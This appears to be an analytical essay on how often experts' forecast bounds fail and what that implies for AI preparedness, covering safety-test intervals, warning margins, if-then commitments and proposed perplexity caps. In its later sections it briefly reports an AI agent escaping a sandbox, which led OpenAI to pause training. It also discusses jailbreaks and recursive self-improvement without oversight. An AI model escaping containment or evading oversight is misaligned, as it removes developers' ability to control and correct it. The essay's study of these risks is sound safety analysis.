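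In most fields the record sets only a loose minimum on the failure rate. If a field has one bound and it failed, that is surprising only if the true failure rate is below about 5%. For two independent bounds that both failed, the threshold is about 22%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. The Soviet bomb, wind power and the first COVID-19 vaccine each provide roughly one independent miss. These cases show that such bounds can fail badly, but not whether 10% or 50% of them do.

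Energy forecasts don't even err in a consistent direction. Wind and solar power became cheaper than experts expected, but forecasts of US nuclear costs were about three times too low for several decades, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?*

How often bounds on epidemics failed depends on the phase of the epidemic and on who is forecasting. Upper limits failed within days when cases were doubling quickly, but the American modellers' combined weekly ranges all held. The two factoring bounds whose outcomes are known, for RSA-129 and for 80-digit numbers, both failed, but better factoring methods caused both misses.

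The evidence on AI is the most plentiful and the least consistent. If the 28 tasks from the 2016 survey were independent and the true failure rate were 30%, the chance of no early arrivals would be about one in 22,000. With a correlation of only 0.15 between tasks, though, the 28 dates provide about as much information as five or six independent ones, and the chance rises to about one in seven. The lack of early arrivals is therefore evidence against a failure rate of 50%, but only weak evidence against 30%. Bounds on AI's mathematical ability did much worse. The superforecasters' 10% bounds failed for both benchmark scores and olympiad gold in the 2022 tournament, and again for the Millennium problems.

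The student theses support a failure rate of about half for latest dates. An average of all these figures would not describe any particular kind of bound, because it would depend on how many famous failures someone chose to include and would treat claims of impossibility as if they were 10% bounds.

### Reviews of old technology forecasts

Large reviews avoid the bias towards famous failures by scoring every forecast in a set. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and if they covered a shorter horizon.

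Under the scoring rule described in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), a forecast succeeded if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with 14% of longer ones.

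Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the waiting time as to underestimate it. This is the most direct evidence that technology forecasts in general are not systematically early or late, but it concerns predicted dates, not the earliest dates that forecasters thought possible. Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Planners should therefore trust experts more on whether something will happen than on when.

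Kott and Perconti got a much more favourable result for forecasts of military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

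The two scoring rules explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist by 2020. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti's rule would count the prediction as a success, but the 30% rule would count it as a failure because the weapon came 15 years early. If it appeared in 2024, Kott and Perconti's rule would count a failure and the 30% rule a success. Because Kott and Perconti's rule accepts any early arrival, it can't show how often technology came much sooner than predicted.

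Kott and Perconti also turned cautious statements, such as a claim that a technology was possible if research went well, into unqualified predictions, which was harsh on the forecasters. But the sample contains only technologies that someone predicted, so a weapon that no one foresaw could not lower the score. They call this a profound limitation because an unforeseen weapon can be the most dangerous kind of surprise.

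Their forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) found a similar difference among 100 innovations that a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. Physical technologies seem to arrive late more often, as driverless cars and laundry-folding robots did.

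Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger review, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, to check at least 400 old long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that the review's results were hard to learn from, and that earlier reviews, including those by Fye, Albright, and Kott and Perconti, had many of the same limitations.

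### Which causes predict the side of a miss

Knowing why a bound failed helps set the next one only if the cause shows which end of the range to move. Better methods are the clearest case because they can only shorten the life of a code. An estimate that assumes today's best method will therefore probably overstate how long the code will last. Better methods explain almost all of the error for RSA-129, but much less of it for Rivest's time-lock puzzle, where the gain came mainly from better processors and software.

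A sudden increase in funding also makes technology arrive early, if it lets people do several stages of work at once. It helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in under a year. But companies spent billions on driverless cars and still delivered them years late. Experts do take funding into account when asked to. When energy surveys told them to assume higher public research spending, they lowered both their median cost estimates and their 10% bounds. The vaccine specialists in June 2020 may have been unable to foresee how much governments would spend, rather than wrong about what the money could do.

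Some forecasters treat their own pace, or the pace of earlier projects, as a limit. Later projects with more help or greater urgency should then finish sooner than the forecasters thought possible. The Soviet bomb is a weaker example of this than it seems, because the American pace turned out to be about right for the Soviet project, and the analysts' main error was in the starting date.

Hidden information explains that error better, but it can push a forecast either way. Analysts did not know about a reactor, and a decade later they suspected hundreds of missiles that didn't exist. Missing information can't be the whole problem, because the wind experts worked in the industry and knew what wind power cost in 2014, and their bounds still failed within five years.

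When growth compounds, forecast errors get larger the further ahead the forecast goes. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may be poor at judging cumulative change and so underestimate how much a technology will improve with experience. The paper presents expert pessimism as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and notes that past forecasts overestimated nuclear power and underestimated renewables.

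Good forecasts are possible even when growth is fast. On 17 March 2020, a group of superforecasters gave a median of about 2.5 million worldwide COVID-19 deaths by the end of March 2021, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. The reported total was 2,818,245, so their forecast was only 11% too low a year ahead. This may be a lucky success that their company chooses to publicize, but it counts against blaming every bad epidemic forecast on exponential growth. The Ebola forecasts, by contrast, were too high, because modellers expected growth to continue after it had slowed.

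Shared causes make many forecasts fail together. Policy and market changes across the energy sector probably lowered the cost of several technologies at once, and ChatGPT completed five tasks from the 2022 AI survey. A planner who relies on ten bounds should therefore not expect one failure in each set of ten, because there may be none for years and then six at once. But a shared cause doesn't affect all technologies equally. Hydrogen stayed expensive while solar power became cheap, and in 2025 AI beat the median forecast for hacking tests but fell short of the one for software repair.

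### Remedies and the evidence for them

Cooke's remedy is to give more weight to experts who did well on test questions. His method multiplies each expert's statistical accuracy by a measure of how informative their ranges are, and can drop experts who fall below a cut-off. If two equally informative experts have accuracies of 83% and 10%, the first gets 89% of the weight. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, reports that combining experts' full uncertainty works better than combining their single-number forecasts, and that weighting by past performance works better still.

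Weighting the experts can't help when all of their ranges miss, because no combination of those ranges gives any probability to an outcome that none of them included. Weighting also works only if the test questions are similar to the real one. Someone who is good at estimating last year's solar panel sales may have no idea when a new kind of panel will arrive.

Interviewing experts in person seems to produce wider ranges. Bistline (2013), in *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations*, asked experts about future gas turbine efficiency and concluded that face-to-face interviews may be important for limiting overconfidence, especially about extreme outcomes. An interviewer can ask what would have to happen for a bound to fail, a question that online forms rarely include.

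*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combined 16 elicitations, with 169 experts, on what five energy technologies will cost in 2030. It found that experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic 10% bounds than those who replied by post or online. Academics and American experts were also less confident than others, so the choice of panel can change a bound. The 2030 costs are still unknown, so although this is evidence that interviews widen ranges, we can't yet tell whether the wider ranges are better calibrated.

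Another approach is to have experts think through the causes of change before they give numbers. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Such briefings might have helped the wind experts, who may have underestimated the effect of auctions, but the same caution about calibration applies.

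Trancik and colleagues suggest asking experts only about what they know best. A chemist who studies materials for capturing carbon could estimate how much energy the process will use, and a model could then convert that estimate into a cost, so the chemist would not have to guess how an industry will develop. They also propose showing experts how costs might change as experience accumulates, because the relationship is often not a straight line.

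### Taking ranges from past errors

The best-supported remedy is to replace the expert's range with one based on the errors of earlier forecasts. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and solar panels. They took five yearly changes in a technology's cost, extended the average trend for up to 20 years and compared the result with the actual cost. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

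In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is proportional to

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* measures how much the yearly change in cost varies, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. Random shocks build up over time, which gives the first term in the brackets. The second appears because the forecaster may have estimated the trend wrongly, and that mistake grows every year. With five past changes, the bracket equals 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year one. Errors ten years ahead should therefore be about five times as large as errors one year ahead, since the square root of 25 is 5.

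The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels using data up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt. Their method gives a median of about $0.15 for 2030, in 2013 dollars, and an 80% range of roughly $0.04 to $0.56. Few experts would give a range that wide for a product whose price had been falling by 10% a year. The method also gives a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

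Nagy and colleagues had made a similar forecast for household solar electricity, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) applied methods tested on more than 50 technologies to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysis. Its forecasts depend on how much of each technology the world builds, which forecasters must judge separately.

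An advantage of ranges based on past errors is that the data already include earlier surprises. Farmer and Lafond note that some of their technologies changed trend abruptly, and that the resulting errors helped set the width of the ranges. The trend models tested in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* were still too pessimistic, though their ranges did better than the experts'. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts erred slightly the other way beyond about 11 years, with costs tending to fall more slowly than predicted.

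Their sample also relies on hindsight. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The method also needs several years of data, so it can't give a date for something that has never happened, such as an AI's first proof of a famous theorem.

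### How far to widen one bound

When there is no trend to extend, a planner can still correct an expert's bound if there is some evidence of how often similar bounds fail. Suppose an expert expects a technology in 14 years and gives a 10% chance that it will come within 6. Assume that the waiting time follows a lognormal curve, which means that its logarithm follows a normal curve. On a normal curve, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the median. The expert's standard deviation is therefore

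ln(14/6) / 1.28 = 0.66.

Suppose that 30% of such bounds fail, which is close to what Shlyakhter's model implies for energy and population forecasts. The true chance that the technology comes within 6 years is then 30%, so 6 years is only 0.52 standard deviations below the median.

If the expert has the right median but the wrong width, the true standard deviation is ln(14/6) / 0.52, or about 1.62. The corrected 10% bound is

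14 × e^(−1.28 × 1.62) ≈ 1.8 years.

If the expert has the right width but the wrong median, the standard deviation stays at 0.66. The true median is 6 × e^(0.52 × 0.66), or about 8.5 years. The 10% bound is still 6/14 of the median, so it moves to

8.5 × 6/14 ≈ 3.6 years.

| | Expert's forecast | Only the width was wrong | Only the median was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that it comes within | 6 years | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
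| 50% chance that it comes within | 14 years | 14 years | 8.5 years |
| 90% chance that it comes within | 33 years | 111 years | 20 years |
| Chance that it comes within 3 years | 1% | 17% | 6% |

Both corrections fit the same failure rate, but they lead to different decisions. If only the width was wrong, a project that takes three years to prepare would have a 17% chance of being too late, but the technology might also take a century, so it would be unwise to spend everything now. If only the median was wrong, the chance of being too late would be 6%, and the technology will very probably arrive within 20 years, so early spending is much less likely to be wasted.

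Counting how many outcomes came before the median date can show which correction is right, whereas counting failed 10% bounds can't. Half of the outcomes should come before that date if only the width was wrong, and about 78% if only the median was wrong. In a set of twenty independent forecasts, that means 10 outcomes or about 16. Counting outcomes after the expert's 33-year date would separate the two cases even better, since 30% should come that late if only the width was wrong and only 2% if only the median was wrong, but few planners can wait that long.

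Fye and colleagues found that timing errors were about equally common in both directions, which favours correcting the width, at least for technology in general. Their success rates also allow a rough check, if timing errors are assumed to follow a lognormal curve centred on the predicted date. If only 14% of long-range events come within 30% of the predicted waiting time, then 10% should come in about the first tenth of it. For a 14-year forecast, that gives a 10% bound of about 1.5 years, close to the 1.8 above. This probably overstates the chance of an early arrival, because predictions that never came true also count as failures.

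Some recent AI forecasts suggest that the error is in the median rather than the width. Experts have repeatedly predicted mathematical milestones too late, though a handful of related successes isn't enough to estimate how far off their medians are. If both the median and the width are partly wrong, and the true median is earlier than the expert's, the corrected bound in this example is between 1.8 and 3.6 years.

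The assumed failure rate matters at least as much as the choice of correction. If 20% of such bounds fail instead of 30%, the corrected bound is about 3.9 years when only the width is wrong and 4.5 years when only the median is wrong. If more than half fail, the median must be too late, because a curve with a median of 14 years can't put more than half its probability before year 6, however much it is widened.

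## What the record means for AI preparedness plans

AI companies and governments often assume a limit on how fast AI will progress without stating it. A company that tests its models every six months assumes that nothing very dangerous will appear and do harm between tests. It makes similar assumptions in deciding how far below a danger threshold to act and when to start building safeguards, as do legislators in setting the date a law takes effect.

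Suppose a company tests a model and finds it just below the company's warning level. An improved model may pass that level the next day, but the company won't find out until the next test, and it will then need time to build a safeguard. If the dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, the warning level has to be below the danger threshold by a factor of at least

2^((*i* + *b*)/*d*),

where *i* is the number of months between tests and *b* is the number of months it takes to build the safeguard.

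Anthropic has published one example of how long such work takes. On 19 February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding "jailbreaks" (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of schedule. Adding the six months between tests brings the total to 13.5 months. If ability doubles every seven months, as the expert panel's forecast of time horizons implied in spring 2026, the margin must be a factor of about 4. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November, it must be about 13. A margin that looked ample in spring could therefore have been far too small by autumn, although time horizons are only a rough stand-in for dangerous abilities.

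Laws take longer. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. In two years, an ability that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold. A law can also be based on the wrong quantity. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers largely assume better models come from more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already finding other ways to improve their models.

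### Test intervals and safety margins

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leading AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they name dangerous abilities in advance and explain how and when they will test for them. Early frameworks included specific numbers for when to test. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had doubled. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months and a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

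In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In one domain, its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company could not confidently predict one. Some tests had also left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the extra three months between tests would require a margin about 1.8 times as large.

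The table gives later versions of the rules. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | When the company tests or reports | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk report every three to six months | Early-warning threshold for automated AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releasing a frontier model, and after unexpectedly large gains | No fixed number |
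| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Alert level meant to trip before the danger threshold |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | Company chooses a margin that allows for later gains |

Anthropic has since revised its policy several times and lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current. Flexible rules let a company test sooner when progress speeds up. They are also harder to enforce, because an outsider can see that a company missed a three-month deadline by three days but can't easily tell whether it tests "regularly" enough.

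The EU code also asks companies to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. That is a forecast of speed, and companies could make it much more useful by publishing a 10% bound and later checking whether it held.

### Thresholds reached before tests or safeguards were ready

It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, whose errors are probably correlated.

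By August, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

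On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, which by then concerned AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on models it expected to build, not models it had observed. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. If METR's suspicion is right, the warning came almost four months late. If it is wrong, Anthropic may have acted before any model met the threshold, as an early warning should allow. The company had also revised the threshold during the year, so its February and November judgments are not directly comparable.

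In biology, the tests themselves were too slow. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The virology forecast failed in a similar way, since AI had matched the experts before most of them thought it possible. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 without waiting for proof, so uncertainty about a threshold does not always leave a company unprotected.

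A safeguard can also be ready but switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February. A plan that assumes a safeguard works once it exists makes the same mistake as the UK's worst case for winter 2020, which assumed that restrictions would stop infections from rising.

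In other cases the warning came from an accident. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also paused training around the same time, according to Fortune (2026), and both companies arranged for METR to review what had happened.

Most of these cases come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes so much about its own shortcomings. They don't show that other companies were better prepared.

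### When a small chance justifies preparing

Suppose it costs 1 to prepare for an event and 20 to be unprepared when it happens, and that preparing prevents the whole loss. If the event has probability *p*, the expected loss from not preparing is 20*p*, so preparing is worthwhile when

20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5%.

If an expert gives the event a 3% chance, the implied expected loss is 0.6, so the planner should save the money. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is 2 and the planner should prepare. Slight overprecision is enough to cause this error. On a normal curve, a bound that the expert expects to fail 3% of the time will fail 10% of the time if the true spread is about one and a half times the expert's estimate.

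Correcting the forecast changes a planner's decision only when the probability is near the cut-off above which preparation is worth its cost. If preparation would prevent a loss 100 times its cost, the cut-off is 1%, and preparing is worthwhile whether the chance is 3% or 10%. If the loss is 20 times the cost and preparation prevents only half of it, the cut-off rises to 10%. Planners may therefore learn more from studying how well a safeguard works than from refining the forecast.

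If a technology will probably arrive eventually, planners have to decide when to start preparing. In the earlier example, an expert expected a technology in 14 years and preparation took three. Starting today instead of next year helps only if the technology arrives during the fourth year, because preparation would be late either way if it came sooner and finished either way if it came later. The chance of arrival in that year is about 2% on the expert's forecast, 5% if only the forecast's width was wrong and 7% if only its median was wrong. If being late means a loss of 20, starting a year earlier is worth about 0.4, 1 or 1.4 respectively. Waiting a year saves only the interest on preparation's cost of 1, unless preparation becomes cheaper or turns out to be unnecessary, so even the expert's forecast could justify starting now.

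Preparing for everything would be expensive, even though these sums might seem to favour it. Suppose experts give each of ten separate risks a 3% chance. They are right about seven, but the true chance of each of the other three is 10%.

| Policy | Cost of preparing | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for none | 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Prepare for all ten | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare only for the three larger risks | 3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

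Widening every forecast range is barely better than doing nothing, while finding the three underestimated risks cuts the total by about 30%. Knowing which kinds of forecast tend to fail is therefore much more useful than a general rule that experts are overconfident.

Warnings also lose credibility when nothing happens. If ten warnings cover independent risks, each with a true chance of 10%, there is a 35% chance that none comes true. Preparing would have been justified each time, but the public would have seen ten false alarms. If people then took later warnings less seriously and preparation became half as effective, the minimum probability that justifies preparing would double. A forecaster can limit this damage by publishing the probability with the warning.

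### Earlier dates, observed abilities or general resilience

One response to the record is to plan for an earlier date than experts give. The best argument for doing so is that some safeguards take too long to build if work starts only once a danger is visible. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. Anyone who waits for a model worth stealing before starting that work will be years late. Governments can also budget for a specific date.

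Recent evidence supports earlier dates for AI research in particular. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A milestone 24 months away at the old pace would then be about 12 months away, with a range of 8 to 18. Anthropic likewise warns in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in 2025 it had been slower than that scenario predicted.

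An earlier date helps much less when there is already little time to prepare. If the corrected 10% bound is 1.8 years and a safeguard takes three years to build, it won't be ready by then even if work starts today. The planner can only pay to build it faster or choose a cruder safeguard that takes less time.

A second policy ties action to what AI can do rather than to a date. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, argued for it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, a developer commits that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will ensure that users cannot easily get that help. People can agree on this commitment whether they expect such a model next year or in 2050, and it requires little of the developer if the model never arrives. Open Philanthropy also considers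 the approach compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, but warns that it depends on accurate tests and that tests are not on track to fill that role.

If-then commitments still depend on a forecast of speed, because someone has to decide how far below the danger threshold to set the warning level. The margin formula above shows how much that forecast can matter. A single model can also pass both levels at once if it improves as suddenly as Google's Minerva did on the MATH benchmark. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its safety case.

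Another weakness is that the company making the commitment usually controls the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. OpenAI changed its thresholds when it replaced its risk ratings in 2025. Some changes are reasonable corrections, but outsiders have trouble telling which ones are, especially if a change comes just before a threshold is reached.

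When lead times are short, if-then commitments work best if the promised action is quick. Building a new safeguard may take seven months, but withholding a model or pausing its training can take a day. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company can do this, though OpenAI said the competitive disadvantage was real.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour general resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policymakers can't resolve the deep disagreements about AI's future, so they should prefer measures that help in many possible futures, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, better incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They also expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. The expert panel's results give that expectation some support, since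 its forecasts about the wider economy held up better than those about mathematics.

The decision rule also supports investing in resilience. Suppose a general measure costs 1 and reduces the loss from any of four different threats from 20 to 12. It saves 8 if one of them happens, so it is worthwhile when their chances add up to more than 12.5%. Four threats with a 4% chance each add up to 16%, which justifies the general measure even though no single threat reaches the 5% needed to justify a measure against it alone. The planner also doesn't need to know which threat will come first.

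Of the three policies, only resilience can help when a danger arrives without warning, and only if the measures are already in place. But hospitals and agencies can't build it quickly either, and a general measure may be too weak against a particular threat. Slow adoption also protects less against misuse than against economic disruption, because one group with a capable model could cause great harm while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy it.

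A sensible plan would therefore decide when to start each safeguard based on how long it takes to build. Work that takes years, such as securing model weights, has to start early. Actions that take days can wait for a test result, if the tests are frequent and reliable. Resilience covers part of what the forecasts and tests miss, so the case for spending on it grows stronger as lead times shrink.

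### Limits on the pace of development

Instead of preparing faster, companies could slow down the technology. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

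perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss, which contains the same information.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not specify where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

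Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not capture those gains, but perplexity falls when a more efficient method produces a better text predictor.

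Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve problems and write code.

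Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly increase a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the leading models' usual rate of 16.6 points a year. A limit on pretraining loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can increase capability without changing that loss.

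Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear model that predicts capability score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% range 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly to them, and companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining.

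Companies might also manipulate their models' perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. A forecaster's logarithmic score has the same flaw. An auditor would easily notice a missing letter, but subtler tricks might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training.

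Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a cap ends. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while it was in force, and a company that broke or outlasted the cap could use them all at once. Progress could then be much faster than any past trend suggests, leaving planners with even less lead time. They still support the proposal because they value the delay, but would prefer one that also limits work on better methods.

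Under OpenAI's proposal, a company must predict a model's loss before training it, which is fairly realistic. Regulators must also know roughly how dangerous a model with that loss will be, which the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 makes doubtful. Larsen and colleagues favour a slowdown now because they consider safeguards already inadequate. Their plan doesn't require anyone to predict which future model will be dangerous, but someone must still decide when it is safe to lift the cap.

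Kaplan assumes less about what loss can predict, so he needs other measures to detect gains from reinforcement learning. He is most concerned about recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which could make past trends a poor guide to future progress. Lorica says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

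*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would depend less on a single measurement. It calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with audits and outside evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can foresee the next jump in ability no better than company staff can, but they might notice it within days instead of at the next scheduled report. With a 3.6-month doubling time, cutting the interval in the margin formula from six months to one week reduces the necessary margin from a factor of about 13 to about 4. The rest of the margin comes from the seven and a half months needed to build the safeguard.
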